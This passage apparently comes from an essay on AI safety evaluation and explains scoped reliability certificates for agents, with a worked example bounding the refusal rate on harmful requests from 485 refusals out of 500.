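A narrow result does harm when it replaces a better test or when the seller describes it as something wider. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) makes this harder by defining a certificate as a lower bound on reliability, stated with its assumptions and scope: the mix of tasks, the model versions and how the parts of the system connect. The certificate covers nothing outside that scope and lapses when the model changes. For the office agent it might read: "With 95% confidence, this version refuses at least 95.4% of harmful requests, if they arrive at the start of a conversation and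 resemble our 500." A single run with 485 refusals can't support a higher figure, even if the requests are a fair sample.
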